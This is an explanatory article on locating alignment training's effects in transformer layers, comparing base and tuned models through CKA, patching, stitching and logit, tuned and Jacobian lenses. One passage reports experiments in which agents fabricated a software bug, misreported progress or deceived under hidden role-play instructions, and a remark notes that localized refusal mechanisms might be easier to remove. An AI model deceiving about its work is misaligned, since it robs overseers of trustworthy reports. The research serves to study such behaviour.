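# Locating where alignment training acts inside transformers by reading layer-by-layer trajectories

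## How a transformer builds its output layer by layer, and what training can change

Nearly all current large language models are transformers, a kind of neural network. A transformer takes text split into tokens (words or parts of words) and computes a probability for every token that might come next. Developers first pretrain the model on a very large body of text. This produces a base model, which continues text fluently but does not reliably answer questions or refuse dangerous requests. Alignment training then makes the model follow instructions, match human preferences and refuse harmful requests. The resulting tuned model has the same architecture as the base model but different weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts.

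Since the architecture stays the same, researchers can run one text through the model before and after alignment training and compare internal states layer by layer to find where the training acts. The answer matters for safety, because a refusal mechanism confined to a few layers would be easier to monitor and probably also easier to remove. It also bears on an older dispute over the "superficial alignment hypothesis", which holds that a model learns nearly everything it knows in pretraining and that later training mainly teaches it a format and a style. Laubrock (2026) points out in *Represented but misread* that, if this is right, alignment training should leave most of a model's internal representations intact and change how the network turns them into an answer.

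### The residual stream

At every token position the network keeps a vector, a list of typically a few thousand numbers. In the standard description, which *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025) sets out, this vector starts as an embedding of the token together with an encoding of its position. Each layer then reads the vector, computes an update from it and adds the update back. Writing h(l) for the hidden state after layer l and u for the update that the next layer computes:

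h(l+1) = h(l) + u(h(l))

Each layer has its own function u. The running vector is called the residual stream because, according to *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025), each layer adds to its input instead of replacing it.

The update has an attention part and an MLP (feed-forward) part. Attention brings in information from earlier token positions, while the MLP transforms each position separately. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability research, gives the update as u(h) = Attn(h) + MLP(h + Attn(h)), where the MLP is applied after attention's output has been added to the stream. Because attention uses earlier positions, the h in u(h) stands for the states at all positions so far. A change at one token can therefore affect the stream at a later token.

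Applying the equation repeatedly gives the last hidden state as the initial embedding plus the sum of all updates. A normalisation step rescales this state to a standard size, and the unembedding, a matrix W with one row per vocabulary entry, turns it into scores:

scores = W · norm(h(L))

Here L is the number of layers. A final softmax function converts the scores, or logits, into probabilities. Normalisation also precedes the attention and MLP parts inside each layer. Barez and colleagues leave it out of their equations because, for a fixed input, it acts almost like multiplication by a constant. That constant can differ between a base and a tuned model, so the raw distance between their hidden states may be larger or smaller than the difference the next layer receives.

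As a hidden state moves up through the layers, it changes from representing the current token to predicting the next one. Lys, Gripon and colleagues (2026), in *Residual Connections and the Causal Shift*, followed this change in Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model with 26 layers, by finding the vocabulary entry nearest to each intermediate state. (Methods that turn intermediate states into vocabulary scores are called lenses.) At the word "chord" in an encyclopedia article, the nearest entry was "chord" itself in the early layers and "into", the next word, from layer 18 onward. Over 1,000 text sequences, the switch came near layer 17, a relative depth of about 0.65. So a difference between two models at layer 3 is a difference between states that still largely encode the input, while at layer 25 the states being compared are close to an answer.

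### Methods of alignment training

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to imitate good answers by continuing next-token prediction on example dialogues. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers use people's comparisons between answers to train a separate reward model that predicts which answer people prefer. They then adjust the language model so that its answers score higher under the reward model, usually with a penalty for moving far from the starting model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses no separate reward model. It takes pairs of a preferred and a rejected answer and raises the probability of the preferred one relative to the other, measured against a frozen copy of the starting model.

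Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) can carry out any of these with far fewer trainable parameters. It keeps the original weight matrix W₀ fixed and trains two thin matrices, A and B, so that the layer uses W₀ + sBA in place of W₀, where s is a fixed scale. At rank 16, a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix needs about 131,000 trainable parameters instead of 16.8 million. LoRA changes only the matrices that the researcher selects before training.

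### Tools for comparing hidden states

Cosine similarity divides the dot product of two vectors by the product of their lengths. It equals 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. It ignores length, so if training only doubles a state, the similarity between the original and the doubled state is still 1.

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares two whole sets of hidden states. The researcher runs the same inputs through both models, stacks the states from one layer as the rows of two matrices X and Y, and subtracts each column's mean. Linear CKA is then

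‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of squared entries. The score is 1 if the inputs lie in the same arrangement relative to one another in both models, whatever the rotation or overall scale. Subtracting the means has a side effect that is awkward for the study of alignment: if training added one identical vector to every hidden state, CKA would stay at exactly 1.

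CKA also runs too high when there are few inputs and many dimensions. Laubrock studied how models judge whether a German text was written by a human or an AI. In three model families, CKA between base and tuned states at the tokens of the texts was 0.97 to 0.999. Because there were only 238 texts and about 4,000 dimensions, Laubrock treats these values as weak evidence that the states are the same. Values at the position where the answer forms ranged from 0.44 to 0.99, and this contrast is more informative.

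A probe is a small classifier, usually linear, that a researcher trains to predict some property of the input, such as whether a request is harmful, from a hidden state. High accuracy shows that the property is decodable at that layer but, as Barez and colleagues stress, not that the network uses it, because later layers may never draw on the information. An expressive probe can also succeed by fitting noise. To guard against this, researchers can train the same probe on randomly assigned labels and report how far the real accuracy exceeds that baseline.

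Activation patching directly tests whether later layers use the information in a hidden state. The researcher records a hidden state in one run, inserts it at the same place in another run, lets the remaining layers compute, and measures how the output changes. This can be done with one model on two inputs or with two models on the same input. With two models, patching every position at one layer amounts to joining the lower layers of one model to the upper layers of the other, which is called stitching.

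### How a difference grows with depth

For one input and one token position, the base-tuned difference after layer l is

d(l) = h_tuned(l) − h_base(l)

Subtracting the base model's residual update from the tuned model's gives its growth:

d(l+1) = d(l) + u_tuned(h_tuned) − u_base(h_base)

where all states on the right are those after layer l. Now add and subtract u_base(h_tuned), the update that the base model's layer would write if it received the tuned model's state. The growth splits into two terms:

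d(l+1) = d(l) + [u_tuned(h_tuned) − u_base(h_tuned)] + [u_base(h_tuned) − u_base(h_base)]

The left bracket, the changed-weights term, compares the new and old weights on the same state, so it is zero at any layer that training did not change. The right bracket, the changed-input term, compares two inputs under the old weights, so it can be large even at a layer whose weights are identical in both models.

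In a toy example, a network has three layers and a single coordinate r, which starts at 0. Layer 1 adds 0.1 to r in the base model and 0.5 in the tuned model. Layer 2 adds nothing in either. Layer 3 has the same weights in both and adds 5 × max(0, r − 0.3), which is zero until r passes 0.3 and then five times the excess.

| After layer | r, base | r, tuned | Difference | Added by changed weights | Added by changed input |
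|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 1.5 | 1.4 | 0 | 1.0 |

The largest jump in the difference, from 0.4 to 1.4, occurs at layer 3, which training never changed. Choosing the layer with the steepest rise would therefore misidentify where the weights changed. This can happen because a signal that one component adds to the stream persists through all later layers, where, as *From Detection to Refusal* (2026) notes, other components can read, transform or amplify it.

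*Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (2026) defines the changed-weights term for a single MLP block and calls it the fine-tuning effect. Nuti, Franzmeyer and Henriques (2025), in *TuCo*, compute it for whole layers and prove a bound on how much the final states can differ. If a shift of size 1 in a base layer's input changes its update by at most B, the final difference is at most the largest running total of the changed-weights terms, multiplied by (1 + B) for each layer. In the toy network, the factors are 1, 1 and 6, so the bound is 0.4 × 6 = 2.4, while the true value is 1.4. In a 32-layer network, a B of 0.1 permits a 21-fold amplification, though real networks may stay far below the bound.

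The difference between the base and tuned models' states can also shrink from one layer to the next. Nuti and colleagues tabulate a two-layer example in which the base model adds a vector v at each layer, while the tuned model adds 2v at the first layer and nothing at the second. The states differ by v after the first layer but are equal after the second, so comparing only the final states would miss that training had changed both layers.

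The changed-input term can be estimated with calculus. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) takes a similar approach, averaging the base-tuned difference over generic text and multiplying it by the base model's Jacobian, the matrix of slopes that relates a small shift at one layer to the resulting shift at the end. This works well for small, smooth changes, but it can fail in cases like the toy network. At the base model's state, r = 0.1, layer 3 is below its threshold and has slope zero, so the estimate predicts a final difference of 0.4 and misses the jump.

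The split involves a choice, since one could equally well evaluate the changed weights on the base model's state. The two versions give different results when the effect of the new weights depends on the state they receive, as it often does. In *Same Targets, Different Computation*, Zhou (2026) took five pairs of base and tuned models with 4 to 32 billion parameters and ran each model's late layers on the earlier states of both, with the cut at a relative depth of about 0.6. Zhou measured the score of the tuned model's preferred token minus that of the base model's, at the first token where the two disagreed. Tuned late layers raised this difference by 0.759 on base states and by 2.439 on tuned states, so about two thirds of their effect depended on changes in earlier layers. One exception is OpenMath2, a Llama model tuned for mathematics. Its late layers added 3.430 on base states and 3.275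 on tuned ones, so they worked just as well without the earlier changes.

### Three meanings of "where"

In the toy network, "Where did training act?" has more than one correct answer. Training changed the weights at layer 1. The hidden states differ from layer 1 onward, and the gap widens most at layer 3. Suppose the model refuses a request whenever r ends above 1. The tuned model ends at 1.5 and refuses, while the base model ends at 0.1 and does not. Interventions on this behaviour point to different layers because each one tests something slightly different. Restoring layer 1's old weights stops the refusal, but so does deleting layer 3, which training never altered. Replacing the base model's hidden state after layer 2 with the tuned model's makes the base model refuse, even though layer 2 does nothing.

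Subtracting the original weights from the tuned ones shows where training changed them. A common measure is the size of the change in a layer relative to the size of its original weights, ‖θ′ − θ‖ / ‖θ‖, again with the Frobenius norm. *The Observer Effect in World Models* (2026) reports values below 0.02 for the early blocks and above 0.10 for the deep ones after fine-tuning, but in a model of orbital trajectories rather than language. In language models, alignment training seldom leaves any part of the network unchanged. Ruscio and Thompson (2026), in *The Geometry of Learning*, compared 14 tuned checkpoints from the Llama 3, OLMo 2, Qwen2.5 and Mistral families with their base models and found changes in every matrix they measured.

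The size of a change is a poor guide to its importance, though. Ruscio and Thompson also used LoRA to fine-tune a model on one group of matrices at a time, with equal numbers of trainable parameters. Updating only the query and key matrices, which determine where attention looks, recovered about 83 percent of the improvement that came from training all groups. Updating only the matrices that write into the residual stream recovered practically all of it. Training can evidently reach much the same result through different weights, so the weights it changed may not be the only ones that could have produced that result. *Fix How It Acts, Not How It Thinks* (2026) describes two 120-billion-parameter models whose stored weights shifted by similar amounts but whose benchmark gains differed. One model's number format had kept the update out of a set of modules that accounted for 43 percent of the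 change in the other.

The base-tuned difference, cosine similarity, CKA and probes fitted to both models show where hidden states differ, but only for the inputs tested. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), prompts from the fine-tuning domain moved the activations roughly three to five times as far as neutral prompts did. A depth profile measured on encyclopedia text may therefore look quite different from one measured on harmful requests. The largest state differences and the largest weight differences can also be in different parts of the network. *Ability Transfer and Recovery via Modularized Parameters Localization* (Jin, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared a general and a mathematical version of Qwen2.5, both already tuned, channel by channel (a channel is one output number of a module). The 1 percent of channels whose activations differed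 most and the 1 percent whose weights differed most overlapped by 3.8 to 5.6 percent, against 1 percent expected by chance.

Finding where behaviour depends on the change requires interventions such as patching, stitching, deleting a layer or scaling an update. How precisely an intervention can locate this dependence varies with its design. When Nuti and colleagues multiplied the changed-weights term by 1.25 at every layer of Llama 2 13B, the model's agreement with Christian beliefs rose by 24 percent. This shows that the term affects behaviour, but not which layers are responsible, because the term was scaled at all of them together.

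Laubrock's experiments come closer to finding a location, and their results somewhat resemble those from the toy network. They measure how well a model tells human from AI texts using d′, which is 0 when it cannot tell them apart and negative when it tends to rank them in the wrong order. On summaries of textbook chapters, the base version of Apertus, an open model with 32 layers, scored 0.43, and SFT lowered this to −0.04. Placing the first 8 layers of the SFT model under the remaining 24 layers of the base model was enough to destroy the discrimination. When Laubrock patched hidden states at layer 16, all of the difference transferred through the states at the question after the text, and none through the states at the text's own tokens. The responsible weights are therefore in the early layers, but by the middle of the network their effect is found at later token positions.

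However, the stitched model scored −0.50, well below either parent. Stitching can put layers into conditions that neither training run prepared them for, so it may itself cause some of the hybrid's behavior. Laubrock therefore claims only that the early weights are enough to transfer the difference to the other network, and leaves open whether the early layers compute it.

### Depth in layers and depth in tokens

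The word "shallow" causes further confusion because it can refer to layers or to tokens. A language model produces its answer one token at a time, and every token requires a pass through all the layers, so a 100-token answer from a 32-layer model is 32 layers deep and 100 tokens long. When Qi and colleagues argued in 2024 that safety alignment is shallow, they meant, as Ruscio and Thompson summarise the finding, that it acts mainly on the first few output tokens. This is compatible with changes in every layer, and a change confined to the last two layers could still affect every token of a long reply.

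The two dimensions also interact. Each token a model emits becomes part of its next input, so once the tuned model has begun with "I cannot" and the base model with "Sure", their inputs differ. Their hidden states would then differ even if their weights were identical. Measuring the base-tuned difference therefore requires giving both models the same fixed text. Zhou compares them at the first token on which they disagree, which is the last position where the preceding text is still the same.

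## Three lenses for reading hidden states: logit, tuned and Jacobian

Running a base and a tuned model on the same fixed text produces two sets of hidden states, but the distance between them does not show what the difference is about. A lens helps by putting the states into words, and researchers mainly use three kinds. Pettyjohn, Sakarvadia and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale*, write the first two as cases of one formula, which also fits the third:

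lens(h) = softmax(W · norm(M h + b))

Here h is the hidden state after some layer, and norm and W are the model's final normalisation and unembedding. The lenses differ only in the matrix M and the vector b.

| Lens | M | b | How researchers obtain the map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit | identity | 0 | no fitting |
| Tuned | trained matrix, one per layer | trained vector, one per layer | training to match the model's final output |
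| Jacobian | average Jacobian, one per layer | 0 | derivatives averaged over a sample of text |

### The logit lens

*interpreting GPT* (nostalgebraist, 2020) introduced the logit lens and applied it to GPT-2. The lens sets the updates of all layers after layer l to zero, so its output is the prediction the model would make if it stopped at layer l.

In the 48-layer version of GPT-2, the results made intuitive sense. After "GPT-3, an", early layers predicted "enormous" or "massive". After "an aut", an intermediate layer predicted "oreceptor" before the later layers settled on "oregressive". Predictions usually approached their final form gradually. In one exception, a text repeated the phrase "when people say plasma", and the model predicted the second "plasma" only in its very last layers, even though it only needed to copy an earlier word.

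The architecture doesn't guarantee that this will work. A network could rotate its vectors at every layer and still compute the same function, and the unembedding would then turn the intermediate states into nonsense. *interpreting GPT* argues that the method works because a residual layer can easily leave its input unchanged, and because weight decay, a penalty on large weights, favours many small changes over a few large ones. Both tend to keep the whole network in one set of coordinates, but in other models these tendencies were too weak.

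### Representational drift and the tuned lens

In *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) found that the logit lens often failed outside GPT-2. In BLOOM and OPT-125M, its top prediction was often the input token in more than half the layers. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, it produced nothing interpretable before layer 21.

They attribute much of this to representational drift, meaning that a network may encode the same feature differently at different depths. They compared covariance matrices, which record how the coordinates of the hidden state vary together, across the layers of the open model Pythia 12B. The matrices were less alike for layers that were further apart. A few coordinates with very large variance also appear abruptly at particular layers. The unembedding is suited to the way the last layer encodes features, so it can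 misread a state from an earlier layer.

The logit lens is also biased, meaning that it systematically gives some words too much or too little probability. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the bias was 4 to 5 bits at most layers. For comparison, the final outputs of the smallest and largest Pythia models compared differed by only 0.0068 bits on the same measure. A word's probability may therefore rise steadily through the layers because the lens underestimates it early on, even if the model's prediction has hardly changed.

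The tuned lens corrects for both problems with a trained matrix A and a trained vector b at each layer. The model itself stays frozen. Training minimises the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the model's final distribution P and the lens output Q:

KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(v) · log(P(v) / Q(v))

The sum runs over all words v in the vocabulary and is zero when the two distributions are equal. Belrose and colleagues start A at the identity and train for 250 steps of about 262,000 tokens each, using held-out text similar to the model's pretraining data where possible. In models of up to 20 billion parameters, the tuned lens predicted the final output much better and with much less bias than the logit lens. A lens trained for one layer also worked fairly well at neighbouring layers. Its loss grew as the covariance matrices became less alike (rank correlation −0.78), as the drift explanation would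 predict.

The tuned lens assumes that a single affine map, a matrix plus an offset, can take a hidden state to the final prediction. Its weakness is that training rewards it for predicting the final output correctly, whether or not the model has worked out that output by layer l. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026), a study of Anthropic's Claude models, shows this with a question whose answer is "red" and whose unstated intermediate step is "Mars". The tuned lens gave "red" from a relative depth of 0.38 onward. "Mars" sometimes appeared in its list, but predictions of the answer crowded it out. The logit lens gave uninterpretable fragments in the lower layers, then "Mars" and then "red" in the upper layers.

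In roughly the first third of the network, the tuned lens hardly used the hidden state. Its matrix stayed close to the identity, and its advantage over the logit lens came from the constant vector b. When Gurnee and colleagues removed b, the two lenses gave almost the same readouts. Early readouts can therefore move smoothly toward the final answer because of how the lens was trained, with little dependence on the input text.

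### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee and colleagues proposed the Jacobian lens in July 2026. It rests on a causal question: if the hidden state at layer l shifted slightly, how would the end of the computation change? For one text, the answer is the Jacobian from layer l to the last layer. The lens uses the average

J(l) = E[ ∂h(L, t′) / ∂h(l, t) ], with t′ ≥ t

where h(l, t) is the hidden state after layer l at token position t. The average runs over positions t, over the same and all later positions t′, and over a sample of texts. The readout is softmax(W · norm(J(l) h)), and replacing J(l) with the identity gives back the logit lens.

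Fitting the Jacobian lens takes many backward passes through the model but no training. The standard version uses 1,000 sequences of 128 tokens, although ten sequences were enough to beat the other two lenses at finding intermediate steps. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the derivative stops at the second-to-last layer because including the last one sometimes added noise.

Averaging is meant to keep a direction's general effect on what the model is disposed to say and remove effects specific to one sentence. This assumes that small shifts have roughly proportional effects and that the average is a fair guide to individual cases. The lens is also limited to concepts that have their own token, so "blackmail", for example, appears as the fragment "black".

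Derivatives do better than a trained map, although both are linear approximations to the same later layers. *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper*, a public review that Anthropic asked for, attributes this to the trained map also capturing whatever tends to accompany a state. Suppose that texts about Mars usually continue with "red", but the model obtains "red" from an earlier token, and no later layer uses the Mars component of the present state. Training would still produce a map that turns Mars into "red", because the two occur together. The Jacobian would not connect them, because changing the Mars component would leave the output unchanged.

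The tuned and Jacobian lenses are closely related. If hidden states were normally distributed and the final state depended only on h(l), then by Stein's lemma the least-squares map from h(l) to the final state would equal the average Jacobian. The lenses differ because real networks meet neither condition, and because the tuned lens predicts only the next token while the Jacobian lens includes effects on later ones. The last difference seems to matter most in practice. According to the review, versions of the Jacobian lens restricted to the current token outperformed the logit lens only mildly in the quantitative tests.

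### What the Jacobian lens found in Claude

Most experiments used Claude Sonnet 4.5. Readouts were noisy in about the first third of the network. Between relative depths of about 0.38 and 0.92, they showed concepts that were often neither in the input nor about to appear in the output. In the last few layers, they showed the next token instead. Gurnee and colleagues call the middle band a workspace, after a neuroscience theory in which a small set of mental contents is available to many processes at once.

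They draw these boundaries from several statistics, including how sharply the readout peaks on a few words and how long a word stays on top from one token to the next. As they acknowledge, all of these come from the lens, so the early layers might look empty only because the lens fails at that depth. In another experiment, which did not use the lens, they replaced the embedding of a country name with a mixture of two countries, in sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit", and varied the proportions. In early layers, the hidden state moved smoothly from one country to the other. From a relative depth of about 0.38, it stayed near one country until the mixture reached a threshold, then switched abruptly to the other. Something does change at that depth, but the earlier layers could still hold content that the model could put into words.

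The band also contained intermediate steps of reasoning. For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens gave "spider". When the researchers swapped the spider direction for the ant direction and left the rest of the hidden state unchanged, the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 such prompts, with substitutes drawn at random from the same category, the swap produced the intended answer 54 percent of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70 percent of the time in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

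Exchanging the intermediate concept took effect at an earlier depth than exchanging the answer did, which is evidence against the spider direction simply containing some of the answer "8". In a second control, the researchers estimated each concept's direction from average hidden states, without the lens, and then split it in two. The part expressible in a few lens directions made up about 10 to 15 percent of the variance, yet exchanging it changed the answer in 61 percent of trials. Exchanging the remainder changed it in 28 percent, and in only 6 percent when the researchers held the concept's lens directions fixed.

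Arithmetic shows the order of steps most clearly. For (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, Opus 4.5 had 21 at the top of the readout at a relative depth of about 0.71, then 42 about 0.08 later, and 49 only in the final layers. Changing the hidden state to represent a different value was effective at the same depths. This second test used differences between average hidden states instead of a lens, so the agreement is good evidence that the readout has the timing right.

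### An outside review and a failed replication

The reviewer accepted that the models store intermediate results in a form that these lenses can partly recover, and reproduced the core results on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model. On some prompts, however, exchanging the answer worked about as well as exchanging the intermediate concept, which weakens the distinction between them. The reviewer was less convinced by details of the structural analysis, which includes the layer band, and thought that some of it might not carry over to other models. In practice, the reviewer expects the lens to suggest hypotheses, but also to produce many false positives and miss some important content.

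An independent replication on GPT-2 small and medium got worse results for the Jacobian lens. It measured how highly each lens ranked the model's own next token. The Jacobian lens beat the logit lens at 0 of 11 layers in the small model and at 1 of 23 in the medium one, by a single rank. Fitting the lens on 150 sequences instead of 30 made no real difference. Leaving out the first positions of each text improved its early-layer ranks by up to a factor of 20, but it still did worse than the logit lens at every layer.

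The choice of measure explains much of this. Gurnee and colleagues report that the Jacobian lens is the worst of the three at predicting the next token, even in Claude. They consider this a merit, because a lens that predicts the output well can hide the steps that lead to it. The logit lens was also first shown to work on GPT-2 models.

In the replication, the Jacobian lens also did worse than the logit lens at predicting tokens one to five places further ahead. This result is harder to dismiss because the Jacobian lens averages over effects on later tokens. In the medium model, the gap was wider at five places than at one. The replication shows that the Jacobian lens is not a general improvement on the logit lens. Neither measure tests for unspoken intermediate steps, however, so whether the Jacobian lens can find intermediate concepts in models as small as GPT-2 remains open.

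### Readable and used: from Dallas to Austin

A word in a lens readout may play no part in the model's answer. *MicroLens* (Zahedi, Zhu and Wu, 2026) demonstrates this on Gemma-3-4B-it, a small Google chat model with 34 layers. To complete the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", for example, the model has to get from Dallas to Texas and then to Austin. Other prompts lead from a city to its country and then to that country's capital. The analysis covers only the prompts the model answered correctly, which were 25 of the 46 about US states and 30 of the 51 about countries.

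The state was readable at two tokens, the city name and the last token of the prompt, "is". At the city name, the Jacobian lens placed the state among its top five words from a median of layer 7 in the American prompts, but the logit lens did so only from layer 22. At "is", the Jacobian lens gave the state from layer 23 and the capital from layer 27. As a control, Zahedi and colleagues looked for a wrong state taken from another prompt. It never entered the top five at the city name, and at "is" it did so for at most 16 percent of prompts at any layer.

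They then edited one hidden state at a time, replacing the component along the old word with a component along a new one:

h′ = h − (h · d_old) d_old + s |h · d_old| d_new

d_old and d_new are unit vectors from a lens, and the strength s was 4. For the Jacobian lens, a word's direction is its row of the unembedding matrix multiplied by the transpose of J(l). For the logit lens, it is the row itself. An edit counted as a success if the model gave the capital of the new state or country.

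| Edit | American prompts | World prompts |
|---|---|---|
| State or country at the city name, Jacobian direction | 92% | 98% |
| State or country at the city name, logit-lens direction | 38% | 25% |
| City itself at the city name | 65% | 85% |
| Random direction | 0% | 0% |
| State or country at the last token | at most 8% | at most 22% |

The 92 percent figure comes from 40 pairs at layer 21, with a 95 percent interval of 82 to 100. Copying the entire hidden state from a prompt about another city gave the same result, which seems to be the most such an edit could achieve. At the last token, the same exchange made the model answer the Dallas question with the state, "California", instead of the intended "Sacramento".

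Zahedi and colleagues conclude that the model computes the capital from the "Texas" representation at the city name, not the one at the last token. In activation patching, copying the whole hidden state at the city name from the other prompt changed the answer up to layer 24 and had no effect from layer 25. Copying the hidden state at the last token changed the answer only from layer 25. So from that layer the last token carries information that determines the answer, but not in the component that reads as "Texas".

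This negative result is open to some doubt, because a failed edit may mean either that the model ignores the concept or that the edit used a poor direction. Jacobian directions worked badly at the last token in other experiments by the same researchers. When they tried to make the last token produce a given word, logit lens directions succeeded for at least 90 percent of items from layers 6 to 8, and Jacobian directions only from layers 22 to 30. But the edit on the Dallas question did make the model say "California", which suggests that the state at the last token acts as a candidate for the output and that the model no longer looks up a capital from it.

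The Jacobian lens can also miss a word at a depth where the model is using it. On prompts that asked for antonyms or French translations, exchanging the word along its Jacobian direction succeeded in at most 1 percent of cases, while copying the word's whole hidden state from another prompt succeeded in 80 to 88 percent. Results were worst for words with many meanings, perhaps because averaging over contexts blurs them.

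The same gap appears in far larger models. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 passages in Spanish and other languages, and the name of the language was readable in every task. Swapping Spanish for French changed the answer when the model had to name the language or an author who wrote in it, but when the model only had to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. Pettyjohn and colleagues, who trained 482 lenses for a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, likewise found that the components where a behaviour is most visible need not be those where intervention works best.

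### A base and a post-trained Claude through the same lens

Gurnee and colleagues make this comparison between a production Claude model and the base model behind it. In two versions of one prompt, a user says they took 1,000 or 8,000 milligrams of Tylenol and that the pain is gone. The lens was applied at the word "is" in that remark, at a relative depth of 0.58. In the post-trained model, it gave "safe" for the normal dose and "unsafe", "dangerous" and "WARNING" for the overdose. In the base model, it gave "pain", "now" and "feels" for both doses.

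Small sets of prompts about bereavement (9), hazards (10) and answers that the model was told to withhold (7) showed the same pattern. In both models, the relevant concepts were at the top of the readout during the answer. In the post-trained model, they usually appeared there earlier, while it was still processing the user's message. These results locate the difference by token position but not by layer, because the summary scores take a median over the whole middle band.

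Another experiment in the same paper comes closer to a causal test of training. The researchers fine-tuned Haiku 4.5 to write short ethical reflections when someone interrupted it mid-task. They then tested it without interruptions on 27 transcripts in which an agent had fabricated a software bug and had to report on its progress. The average dishonesty score fell from 0.25 to 0.07. When they removed the lens directions for 176 words related to ethics and reflection throughout the middle band, the fine-tuned model's score rose back to 0.22, while the original model's stayed at 0.25.

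In a second test, on role-play with hidden instructions to deceive, training lowered the score from 0.38 to 0.05. The removal raised it to 0.23, undoing less of the gain than in the first test, and also made the original model worse. Much of the effect of this training evidently passes through the middle band, but the weights responsible could be elsewhere. The researchers edited the whole band at once, so the result does not show which of its layers matter.

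### One lens for both models, or one for each

For the comparison of the two Claude models, Gurnee and colleagues write that they applied the lens "identically to both", but they do not say whether they computed one average Jacobian or two. This is more than a technical detail. Leaving out normalisation and the unembedding, the difference between the two models' readouts with separate Jacobian lenses is

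J_tuned h_tuned − J_base h_base = J_base (h_tuned − h_base) + (J_tuned − J_base) h_tuned

The first term on the right is the difference between the base and tuned models, read through a single lens. The second comes from the change of lens and can be large even where the hidden states are equal.

The toy network from the previous section shows how much the results can differ. Its coordinate r ends at 0.1 in the base model and 1.5 in the tuned model, because r crosses layer 3's threshold only in the tuned model. A lens for this network estimates the final r from an intermediate r. The slope of the final r with respect to the intermediate r is 1 at every layer of the base model, but 6 before layer 3 in the tuned model.

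| After layer | Difference in r | One Jacobian lens, from the base model | Separate Jacobian lenses | Separate tuned lenses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (input) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.4 |
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 2.9 | 1.4 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 2.9 | 1.4 |
| 3 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |

Tuned lenses trained separately for each model show the full final difference at the input, before any layer has run. Because this example has only one input to fit, a trained offset is enough to reach each model's final value from any depth. Real lenses must fit many inputs and could not do this perfectly, but the finding that the tuned lens relies on its constant vector in early layers suggests that the problem also occurs in practice. If alignment training makes "I" or "sorry" more common in the outputs, a lens trained on the aligned model can learn to favour these words at every layer, and a researcher might then conclude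 that training had changed the earliest layers. Separate Jacobian lenses err differently in this example, showing a gap of 2.9 that later shrinks, although the actual difference never shrinks.

A shared lens avoids these artefacts but can misread the tuned model. As the previous section showed, the base model's Jacobian misses the jump at layer 3 in the toy network, and so misses the tuned model's refusal. Even the logit lens requires a choice between a shared lens and a separate one for each model, because training may have changed the final normalisation and the unembedding.

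Belrose and colleagues tested how well a tuned lens trained on one model works on a fine-tuned version of that model. They trained one lens on LLaMA-13B and another on Vicuna-13B, a chat model fine-tuned from LLaMA-13B. They then used the LLaMA lens on Vicuna, copying A and b for every layer but keeping Vicuna's own unembedding. On conversations from a helpfulness and harmlessness dataset, they found no significant difference between the transferred lens and the one trained on Vicuna. On text like LLaMA's pretraining data, the transferred lens was worse by at most 0.3 bits per byte and still clearly outperformed the logit lens. They conclude that fine-tuning had little effect on the representations that the tuned lens uses.

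This is encouraging for shared lenses, but it does not settle whether they work for alignment training. The test covers one pair of models and measures how well the lens forecasts the final output on average. It could miss a change confined to a few tokens, such as the start of a refusal, or a change in an intermediate step that leaves the output the same. At about four bytes per token, the worst case also exceeds one bit per token, which is not negligible.

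A shared lens is the safer starting point for locating differences, because equal hidden states then always give equal readouts. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, whose estimate the previous section described, in effect computes only the first term of the equation above. Adding a second lens, fitted to the tuned model, can then show how much the result depends on the choice of lens. If training left the embeddings unchanged, the lenses can also be checked at the input, where the two models' states are identical and any difference in the readouts must come from the lenses.

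## Deleting and swapping layers: evidence for stages of computation

Lens readouts usually approach the final prediction gradually. Many researchers explain this with the iterative refinement view, according to which a guess about the next token forms early and each layer nudges it toward a better one. Suppose the model had to predict from the hidden state h alone, and let E(h) be its loss, which is high when the correct token gets a low probability. For a small update u,

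E(h + u) ≈ E(h) + ∇E(h) · u

where ∇E(h) points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest. Iterative refinement means that the product ∇E(h) · u is negative at most layers, so that each update lowers the loss a little. Neighbouring layers would then do overlapping work, and the network should survive the removal of any one of them.

Under the rival circuit hypothesis, particular components have distinct jobs. For example, some attention heads (the parallel units within a layer's attention part) continue a sequence that occurred earlier in the text, and some MLP neurons seem to hold a particular fact. Removing such a component should break whatever depends on it. The dispute matters for locating alignment training because the depth of a change could show which kind of processing had changed if layers were specialised, but would reveal little about the change's nature if all layers did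 much the same work.

### Removing one layer or exchanging two

Lad, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, tested how much single layers and their order matter. They studied 16 base models from five families (GPT-2, Pythia, Microsoft's Phi, Llama 3.2 and Qwen2.5), with 124 million to 6.9 billion parameters and 12 to 48 layers. In the eight GPT-2 and Pythia models, they deleted each layer in turn by setting its update to zero. In separate runs, they swapped each layer with its neighbour. They did not retrain the models.

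Let u₁ and u₂ be the updates of two neighbouring layers and h the state that enters the first.

| Run | State after the pair |
|---|---|
| Intact | h + u₁(h) + u₂(h + u₁(h)) |
| First layer deleted | h + u₂(h) |
| Layers swapped | h + u₂(h) + u₁(h + u₂(h)) |

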